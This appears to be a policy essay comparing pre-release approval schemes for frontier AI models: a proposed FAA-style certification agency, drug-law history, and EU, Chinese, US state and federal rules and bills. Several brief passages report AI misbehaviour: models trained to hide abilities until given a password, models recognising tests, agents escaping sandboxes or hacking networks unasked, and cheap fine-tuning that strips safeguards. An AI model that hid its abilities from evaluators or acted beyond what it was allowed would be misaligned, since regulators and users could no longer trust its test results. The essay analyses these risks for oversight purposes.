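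*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a detailed scheme for approving models, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft types. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would run it. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sell it to the public, hospitals and other businesses through a cloud company.

Before training, the developer reports how much computation it plans to use. Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations needs certification, and the agency can also require it for a smaller model with an unusual design. Developers of other models have nothing more to do. If a model needs certification, the agency and the developer discuss which abilities would be hard to prove safe, while the design is still easy to change.

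The developer then applies for permission to train. Its application describes the model's design and data, the training schedule, the safety measures, and the security of the data centres. The developer also predicts how well the model will do on particular tests at several points in training, with a range around each prediction. A board of outside experts and senior agency officials checks the application and can order inspections. Training can't start unless the board is convinced.

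The board decides how much security to require based on the developer's predictions. A developer pays for protection it doesn't need if it overestimates the model's abilities, and risks a pause if it underestimates them. Suppose the developer expects the model to solve 40% to 50% of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training, but it solves 70%. The developer then has to revise its later predictions and may have to strengthen security. The board can stop the run if it wouldn't have approved the training given the new predictions.

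While the model trains, the agency and the developer agree on what the developer will have to prove. The agency takes the lead on a list of requirements, called the *certification basis*, and the developer plans experiments for each one. Aviation requirements can be very specific. For example, an airliner's emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. An AI model that could use the internet on its own might get special conditions too.

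One requirement for the example model might be that fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts to get help with a biological weapon succeed. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need about 30,000 test attempts with no successes to show this, and the attempts would have to resemble what real attackers do.

After training, the developer runs the experiments and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The agency gets full access to the model. It repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the developer which ones, and can add its own.

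If the evidence that the model meets a requirement is too weak, the board can ask for more. If the model can't meet the requirement, the developer can retrain it, but must then repeat a large share of the tests. The developer can also ask for a narrower release. The example developer might give up public access and sell only to hospitals, which would remove any requirement that applied only to public use.

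Once the model has met every requirement, the board considers the risks together and makes the final decision. If the board approves the model, the developer receives a *deployment card* specifying where and how it may offer the model. The card can also require monitoring or an emergency shutdown procedure. Any deployment outside those terms is illegal, including use by the developer's own staff. The agency would certify only the model, so the hospital's dosing software might still need approval from a health regulator.

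After release, the developer must retest the model as new techniques appear, report incidents, notify the agency before retraining the model to fix a safety problem, and admit inspectors. If the developer breaks the conditions, the agency can fine it, or suspend or revoke the certificate.

### Where the scheme could fail

Salvador identifies five problems that need much more work, one of which is cheating. A developer could get one model certified and run another, or secretly let its staff use an uncertified one. Researchers have shown that a developer might also train a model to hide its abilities until it receives a password. Volkswagen used a similar trick in 11 million diesel vehicles, whose software cut emissions only during laboratory tests. In August 2015 an employee told regulators about the software, against supervisors' instructions. Salvador therefore wants rewards and legal protection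 for whistleblowers, along with technical ways to check that the model in use is the one that passed.

The list of requirements may also leave out the danger that matters most. Aviation regulators built theirs from decades of experience with crashes, while frontier AI is only a few years old. AI regulators may assume that nothing much worse than past accidents can happen, or they may approve each safeguard separately and miss that several could fail together.

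Even with a perfect list, the developer has to prove that the model meets it. Engineers can calculate the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch, which the FAA limits to 0.0001, but nobody can yet calculate such a figure for a frontier model. The 2026 incidents suggest this problem is harder than Salvador expected, because Mythos 5 behaved worst in a situation that Anthropic's usual tests didn't include.

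A fixed computing threshold also goes out of date. Salvador cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months, while the computing that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Over four years, the same abilities become 256 times cheaper (64 × 4). Matching a model that cost $150 million in 2024 would cost about $600,000 in 2028 and take only 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to cover such models would bring in many small developers, but raising it to limit the agency's workload would exempt more of the dangerous models. Salvador suggests tiers, with only a reporting requirement in the lowest.

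The remaining problem is delay, which Salvador fears could end the United States' lead. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 32.5 months to review a new drug in 1980 and 11 months in 2022. In the earlier example, testing justified a delay of at most five months, so an 11-month review would do more than twice as much harm as good.

Salvador's best answer is to plan the experiments during training, so that only running them and the final review are left for afterwards. Most experiments on software are much quicker than clinical trials. But Salvador assumed that each developer would release a new generation of models every one to two years and that few companies would apply. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and by December AISI had tested an early version of Mythos 5.2. If more than 200 models exceed the threshold by 2030, as forecasters expect, the agency will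 need a much shorter procedure for updates.

### What makes approval strict or lenient?

Two schemes with the same steps can have very different effects, depending on who must prove safety, what counts as safe, what happens if the regulator doesn't respond, and how approval can end. The history of US drug law shows how much these choices matter.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine given mainly to children with strep throat. The company had tested its flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The law didn't require safety tests. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't.

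Under the 1938 law that followed, a company had to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but could start selling after 60 days if the FDA didn't object. In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She thought the evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the time the company withdrew the application in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The United States had 17 known cases. An overworked or less determined official could have let thalidomide onto the market by not objecting within 60 days.

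In 1962, Congress ended the rule that let a company sell a new drug if the FDA did not object in time. Each new drug now needed the FDA's explicit approval, with a decision normally due within 180 days, and the company had to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe.

| Choice | US drug law, 1938 | US drug law, 1962 | *Certified Safe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to provide the proof? | Company, but the FDA had to act to stop a sale | Company | Developer |
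| What must it prove? | The drug is safe | The drug is safe and works | The model meets every agreed requirement |
| What if the regulator doesn't respond? | Sales can begin after 60 days | Sales can't begin | Release can't begin |
| How can approval end? | After a hearing | After a hearing, or at once for an imminent hazard | The agency can suspend or revoke it |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose tests show that five out of ten models are safe and one is dangerous, but leave doubts about the other four. Five models are released if developers have to prove safety, and nine if the regulator has to prove danger. When models can recognise tests, many results may be unclear, so the burden of proof could decide more cases than the tests do.

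The law also has to define "safe". It could allow almost no added risk, require the developer to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or have the regulator weigh the risk against the benefits. The FDA weighs risks against benefits, which is why it can approve a cancer drug with dangerous side effects. That comparison is much harder for a general-purpose model, because the benefits may go to millions of office workers while the risk falls on everyone.

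Treating an agency's silence as approval protects developers from a slow agency but leaves the public exposed if the agency is understaffed. A sensible compromise is a fixed deadline after which the developer can ask a court to order a decision, but can't release the model in the meantime.

Withdrawing approval works only if someone can take the system out of use. In January 2024 the FAA grounded 171 Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft after a panel blew out of one in flight. A developer could likewise switch off a hosted model, but it could not switch off other people's copies of an open-weight model, so publishing the weights needs a stricter test.

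### Could a government agency do this well?

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a major history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell raised serious doubts about regulating AI this way in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Drug approval depends on large samples and well-defined risks. The FDA can compare heart problems among thousands of patients who took the same pill, but AI has no similar record of harm. Carpenter and Ezell also worried about false test results and about having too many developers to supervise.

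Their statistical objection is strong against any promise that a model is safe, but weaker against requirements that inspectors can check directly, such as a secure data centre or a working shutdown procedure. Carpenter and Ezell also noted that approval has an advantage, because a drug company that will need it for its next product has good reason to behave well now. Salvador thinks this applies to AI too, since new models overtake old ones within a year.

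Finding enough experts may be difficult. The FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists. Only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government. Salvador suggests hiring academics as consultants and leaving more of the testing to trusted developers. AISI has shown that a government can recruit people who can test frontier models.

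Relying on trusted developers is riskier. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing concealed information about a flight-control system. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Salvador's evidence that certification works is that US commercial aviation had only two deaths since 2010. That count leaves out both 737 MAX crashes, which happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia. It also predates the January 2025 collision over Washington that killed 67 people, though that accident had little to do with how the FAA certifies aircraft.

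Another proposal is to have developers buy regulatory services from private companies that the government oversees. Those companies could pay better salaries, but Salvador doubts that a few frontier developers could support a competitive market. A private regulator with only three or four possible customers would also have a strong reason to please them.

Large developers may come to like an approval requirement because it keeps rivals out. Research on product approval has found that larger, older producers tend to get faster decisions and need less evidence. Industry fees paid for $2.4 billion of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024. Fees help an agency hire reviewers, but they make it depend on the companies it regulates.

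Salvador thinks subsidies would easily solve the problem for small developers, since few of them train frontier models. That seems too optimistic, because expensive approval could become one reason so few do. A subsidy also wouldn't help a small company much if its larger rivals had shaped the requirements.

Approval also gives the government power. An administration that was angry with a developer could delay its next model and use paperwork as the excuse. This fear is realistic after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which Judge Lin found that the government had punished the company for public criticism. Published criteria, written reasons, deadlines and appeals to a court would make such abuse harder. The secret reviews that VandeHei describes lack these protections, so an approval law that included them could restrain officials who already have informal power over releases.

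### Limits in the US Constitution

Mark and Scher (*Governing AI R&D*, 2025) examine how US courts would treat an approval requirement. The First Amendment protects speech, and computer code can count as speech. They expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. A model's answers would probably count as the speech of the person using it. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on any of this.

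If the First Amendment applies, a licence is a *prior restraint*, a government restriction imposed before the speech takes place. Courts can accept a licensing scheme with four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, court review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The last safeguard is hard to reconcile with drug-style approval, in which the company has to prove its case. A statute might combine the two by requiring the developer to supply the evidence and the regulator to defend any refusal in court.

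The government may not need these safeguards if a court finds the rule *content-neutral*, meaning that it doesn't single out particular ideas or topics. A rule about whether an agent escapes from a sandbox should be fairly easy to defend as content-neutral, because it concerns conduct. A rule against giving instructions for a biological weapon is more likely to count as a restriction on content. The government would then have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn.

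Mark and Scher think it could meet that test for biological weapons. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government ban even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups. Mark and Scher are less sure about loss of control, which some judges might find too speculative. The government's case is stronger now than when they wrote, because it can point to the attack on Hugging Face.

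A president probably couldn't create an approval system without Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher found no agency with such permission covering AI models in general. The June order against Anthropic relied on export law, and no court tested whether that law authorized it.

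Even with a new statute, the agency might struggle to update its rules in time. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take 90 more. That adds up to seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. Getting permission to collect new information from developers can take more than 200 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from these procedures. That would save a lot of time, but it would also remove public comment, which gives small companies and independent researchers a chance to object when a rule favours large developers.

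An AI developer might have a right to a hearing before a regulator takes away its licence. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia couldn't suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be liable. In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as it can when it seizes spoiled food.

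Mark and Scher suggest licences that expire unless the developer renews them, because a company has a weaker legal claim to a licence that has run out. Salvador's certificates need no regular renewal, which saves work for both sides. An expiry date seems better for AI, since it would make the developer produce new evidence when the old tests no longer reflect what people can do with the model.

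## What does current law require before release, and of whom?

No Western government runs a scheme like the one in *Certified Safe*. Suppose the developer in that example, an American company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, finishes its model, which took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and wants to sell it around the world. It has to notify the European Commission, publish a report in California and, from 1 January 2027, register in New York. It can also volunteer for a US federal review. It needs officials to accept the product before launch only in China.

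### The EU's rules for the largest models

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build from them. For example, if a hospital's dosing software runs on a developer's model, the software is a system. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for models through its AI Office.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its *provider*, usually the developer, must document how it built and tested the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider has heavier duties if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for systemic risk.

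Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The example model reaches that threshold 5% of the way through training. But its developer planned the size of the run in advance, so the two weeks probably start before training does.

The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Notification doesn't start a waiting period, so a developer that has finished its safety work could release the model the day after notifying the Commission.

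That safety work includes trying to make the model misbehave, assessing and reducing systemic risks, and protecting the weights from theft. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that developers following the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If it isn't, they must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

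The Code bans dangerous releases, but each developer applies the ban to itself. A developer that doesn't follow the Code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself and require changes. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model (the Act's *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission). A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*Article 101*, as published by the European Commission). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million.

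These are serious powers over a hosted model, but a recall would achieve much less against an open-weight one. The Act still doesn't exempt open-weight developers from the systemic-risk duties. The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and would use its stronger powers if those fail.

The Commission's guidelines may cover some models that never go on sale. The Commission considers that a company can place a model on the market by using it for internal processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. A model that writes most of the code for a developer's chatbot could arguably qualify. It's less clear whether a model that only does research on its successor would, and that case worries Stix and colleagues most. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

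### High-risk systems, postponed

The Act's other main set of rules covers *high-risk* systems. These include AI for a fixed list of sensitive uses, such as hiring or education, and AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products. Before selling such a system, its provider must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a documented check that the system meets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

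For most of the listed uses, the provider does this check itself. For many medical devices, an independent organisation called a *notified body* must first issue a certificate, and it can refuse. Software that suggests doses would normally count as a medical device, so the hospital's tool could need a certificate even though the far more powerful model inside it doesn't.

The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. They now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to the regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the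 AI Act* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates. Fixed dates were sensible, because otherwise anyone who could slow down the standards could have delayed the law.

In the meantime, ordinary medical-device law still applies to dosing software.

### Who counts as the provider?

EU law gives each company in the chain a role, and the duties depend on the role.

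| Role | Who has it | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Develops a system or model, or has one developed, and offers or uses it under its own name | The developer for the model; whoever built the dosing software for the system |
| Deployer | Uses a system under its own authority | The hospital |
| Importer | EU company that brings in a system bearing a foreign company's name | A Dublin firm that sells an American dosing product |
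| Authorised representative | Person or company in the EU that accepts a foreign provider's written mandate | The American developer's appointed contact in the EU |

The hospital's own technical staff built the dosing software, so the hospital is probably both provider and deployer, and would have to do the provider's paperwork. If it had bought a finished product from a software company, that company would be the provider.

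A non-EU developer must appoint an authorised representative before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market, unless the model qualifies for the open-source exemption. This gives the Commission someone in the EU to deal with. Brazil wanted X to appoint a local representative for a similar reason.

The Act gives the cloud company no role of its own. The list of operators in the European Commission's *Article 3* includes product manufacturers and distributors as well as the roles in the table, but not hosts. A host has duties only if it also fits one of those descriptions, for example by selling the dosing software under its own brand. The omission is strange because the host may be the only company that can stop a faulty model in 300 hospitals at once.

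### How the duties move to another company

Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's text, a company becomes the provider of somebody else's system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the company only changes the name, a contract can divide the duties differently.

If the hospital buys a general office assistant and starts using it to calculate doses, the hospital has changed the assistant's purpose and becomes its provider. The original company stops being the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the hospital. Since the 2026 amendment, it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the hospital access for testing.

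This cooperation is a good solution when an operator has a duty but lacks the information to carry it out. Unfortunately, the original company doesn't have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of sale might therefore leave the hospital to carry out a provider's duties without the original company's help.

Two other rules limit the damage. The developer of a general-purpose model must still give information to anyone who plans to build a system on it, unless the open-source exemption applies. The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and access it needs. The exception may also be narrower than it looks. Draft Commission guidelines from May, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk from the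 start unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer alone wouldn't be enough if such uses remained feasible and foreseeable.

In June the AI Office was still drafting guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification and how companies should share these duties, according to CERRE.

### A worked example of modifying a model

The Commission treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

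Suppose a start-up retrains an open-weight model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The start-up's threshold is 10²⁵ operations if it knows that figure and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ if it doesn't. The costs below use the earlier figures for H100 chips at $2 an hour.

| Extra training (operations) | Rough cost | New provider if the original figure is known? | If it isn't? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁰ | $200 | No | No |
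| 10²³ | $54,000 | No | No |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | $2.7 million | No | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $6.5 million | Yes | Yes |

In the third row, the start-up can avoid becoming a provider by finding out how much computation the original took.

The first row is more worrying. CFG put the cost of fine-tuning away a model's safeguards at as little as $200, which buys about 1/27,000 of the computation at which the start-up would become the model's provider. The start-up could therefore remove every safeguard without becoming the provider. The rule works well for its stated purpose of sparing thousands of small businesses a developer's paperwork, but it measures the wrong thing for safety. Even above the threshold, the start-up only has to document its own changes and new training data, not the whole model.

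### China's filing system

China's main rule depends on who can use a service and has no computing threshold. It comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in 2023. A company whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and make a filing. In practice, this covers most chatbots open to the public.

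The duty falls on the company that offers the service, even if it does so through a programming interface. A business that builds an app on an already filed model can usually register locally, which is simpler. A developer that uses a model only for its own work has no duty under these rules, and neither would a hospital whose tool is for its own doctors.

Filing works as permission. The company submits its assessment to the provincial branch of the CAC, which reviews it and passes it to the national office. Officials can test the service and send the application back. The CAC publishes the names of services that get through, which numbered 302 by the end of 2024. If a company breaks the rules, the authorities can order it to suspend its service and penalize it under China's cybersecurity and data laws. They can also have a service based abroad blocked.

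China has the strictest pre-release procedure of any government discussed here, but it designed the procedure largely to prevent harmful content, not to address the dangers of AGI. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies prepare at least 2,000 test questions on matters such as political content and discrimination, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but it would be far too high for biological weapons. The standard also doesn't test whether an agent will escape from a sandbox.

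China's filing duty currently begins with public release, but this may change. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. Such standards could cover training and internal use.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish reports and safety frameworks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general must seek in court.

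The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A small frontier developer's report needs only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It has 72 hours to report a serious incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

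Neither state can block a release because of what the developer reports. A large developer could publish an alarming assessment and release the model at the same time. The main legal constraint would be its own safety framework, which it must follow. If the developer had promised in the framework not to release such a model, the release would break the law, but a violation would be much harder to prove if the framework were vaguer. As with the EU's Code, the developer writes the standard that binds it, but the states' penalty is much smaller. A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of a $20 billion turnover, while the EU's maximum is 3%.

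New York's legislature came closer to a real ban in an earlier bill text, which would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, or for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The developer's own use of the model would have counted as deployment, except for training and evaluation. The bill would also have required yearly independent audits.

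The final text omits both the ban and the audits, and "deploy" now means only making a model available to others. Under the law, the attorney general can seek only money penalties, although other state laws may offer more powers. Developers fairly complained that the ban's "unreasonable risk" standard gave them little idea of what a court would accept, but the ban would at least have let a court stop a dangerous release.

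Legislators also dropped two liability rules from the earlier bill. One would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers, and the other would have let courts disregard company structures set up to avoid liability. The final law instead preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. If a New York hospital's AI caused a disaster, the developer could still argue that the host was responsible, and the host could blame the hospital.

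New York added one useful rule about control. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model changes. The law does not let the regulator reject a complete and truthful statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous, so the requirement is weaker than a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, so compliance depends mostly on companies wanting to obey the law.

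A privately held developer has to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, so a private OpenAI would have to list Microsoft, which owns about 27%. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%. If OpenAI went public, it would no longer have to list Microsoft, even if Microsoft kept all its shares and continued to supply the computing.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and has similar transparency rules. It requires annual audits starting in 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster says are the first that any state has required of large frontier developers. An auditor can discover that a company isn't following its framework, while a regulator reading the company's own summary may miss this. But the audits aren't tied to releases, so a developer that releases a new model every four months could release three between audits.

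### Washington's voluntary review

The United States has no general federal law on frontier models. The closest equivalent is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

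Whether a model is covered depends on its skill at cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified set of tests. This approach can cover a small model that is good at hacking, which a computing threshold could miss. But because the tests are classified, a developer can't work out whether its model is covered, and the public can't check whether the NSA applies the same standard to every company. The tests also leave out biological weapons and loss of control, except where cyber skills are involved.

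Developers face no penalty for staying out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Anthropic and OpenAI had already voluntarily agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, access to major models before and after release.

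Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The suspension was legally compatible with section 3(c), which limits only what the government can do under that part of the order. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, such as export controls, so officials could still block a release. Since June the review has also been less voluntary in practice than on paper, because a developer that declines it has to consider what the government might do next.

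On 29 September, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The Accord may produce better evidence about how developers manage risk, but it doesn't make any release depend on what the auditors find.

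### Permission or disclosure?

| Rule | Trigger | Duty before release | Who has the duty | Can anyone refuse permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, largest models | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Notify, test, reduce risks | Provider of the model | No, but the Commission can seek restriction or withdrawal |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | A listed use or a regulated product | Conformity assessment | Provider of the system, including a company that takes over the role | A notified body can, for some products |
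| China's 2023 measures | Public service that can influence opinion | Security assessment and filing | Company offering the service | Yes, in practice |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report | Developer | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report; large developers also file a disclosure statement | Developer | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency duties; yearly audits from 2028 | Developer | No |
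| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber ability, judged by the NSA | Up to 30 days' government access, if the developer agrees | Nobody; developers volunteer | Not under the order |
| White House Accord | A company's signature | None for a particular release | Companies that signed | No |

China's filing and the notified bodies' certificates amount to permission. The three state laws require disclosure, and Illinois also requires audits. The EU's rules for the largest models fall between disclosure and permission, because developers must test their models and reduce the risks but don't need anyone to approve the result. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can disclose to the government alone, and the Accord adds outside scrutiny of the company. An American developer can therefore release a frontier model at home without any official's approval, unless the government uses another power to stop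 the release, as it did in June.

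## What would the bills before the US Congress add?

Several bills in Congress would give the federal government a formal role in AI releases, but only one introduced so far would make a release depend on a government reviewer's conclusion. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026, and any still pending will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, so their wording still matters.

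### Compulsory testing

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would create a programme at the Department of Energy to test "advanced" AI systems. Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requests, which could include code, training data and weights. A developer that didn't comply couldn't deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

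The bill doesn't require a model to pass the department's tests. The department would send the developer a report on the risks it found, and the developer could then release the model however serious those risks were. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing the tests. A developer that has handed everything over is probably complying, so it could release the model before the results arrive. But if the department decided that taking part means finishing the tests, it could delay the release indefinitely.

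S. 2938 makes more sense as a way to collect evidence than as a safety check. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing, and the programme would end after seven years.

The American AI Security Act comes closer to setting a standard that models must pass before release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30 (New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*).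 Developers would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances for this work.

If the NSA misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. The two periods add up to 60 days, the same as the FDA had under the 1938 drug law. Frances Kelsey could restart the FDA's 60 days by asking for more evidence on thalidomide, but the NSA probably couldn't do the same, because it would get only one extension. The benefit is that developers would know the longest they might have to wait. At $1 billion a month in lost benefits, a 60-day delay costs about $2 billion. In the earlier example, testing would then need to catch only 20% of problems to justify the delay, compared with 30% for a three-month delay.

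The larger problem is that the NSA would check whether a model *can* break into a company's network, which would not necessarily show whether the model would do so unasked, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the most detailed bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It uses the familiar threshold of 10²⁶ operations and sorts developers into three tiers by their finances over the past 36 months.

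| Tier | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Also follow a published safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register, and report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Also hire a licensed private verifier for continuing assessments |

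The word "and" in the second column leaves a gap. A company that spent $20 billion developing a superintelligence but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, so it would not have to undergo an audit or report regularly on internal use. Safe Superintelligence is the obvious example, since it plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence.

The bill also lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as the estimates in *Certified Safe* suggest, in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.3 × 10²⁵. The bill wouldn't cover the new model, and only Congress could change that.

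The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or test it. This excludes internal use, which the bill covers separately. Large developers must normally send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, and the verifiers must assess those risks too. Separate rules are better than stretching "deploy" to cover internal use, because a company can't avoid them by arguing that its staff aren't third parties.

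This bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change to a model's deployment that calls for a new risk assessment, and gives publishing the weights as one example. A developer that had sold a hosted model for a year would therefore have to publish a new report before releasing the weights, but would not need anyone's approval.

A verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the verifier finds a weakness, the developer must explain within 14 days what it will do about it, and the verifier then says whether that is enough. The bill itself doesn't require the developer to follow the verifier's advice, though the Commerce Department's regulations might. A verifier must refer a model to the commerce secretary within 72 hours only if the danger is imminent.

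### Emergency orders

The secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. This requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which broadly means a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of property damage. A provisional order can last 45 days and needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first. It can also demand a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order. It can't go to court until the order becomes final, unless it makes a constitutional claim. Final orders last 90 days, and the secretary can renew them on a new finding.

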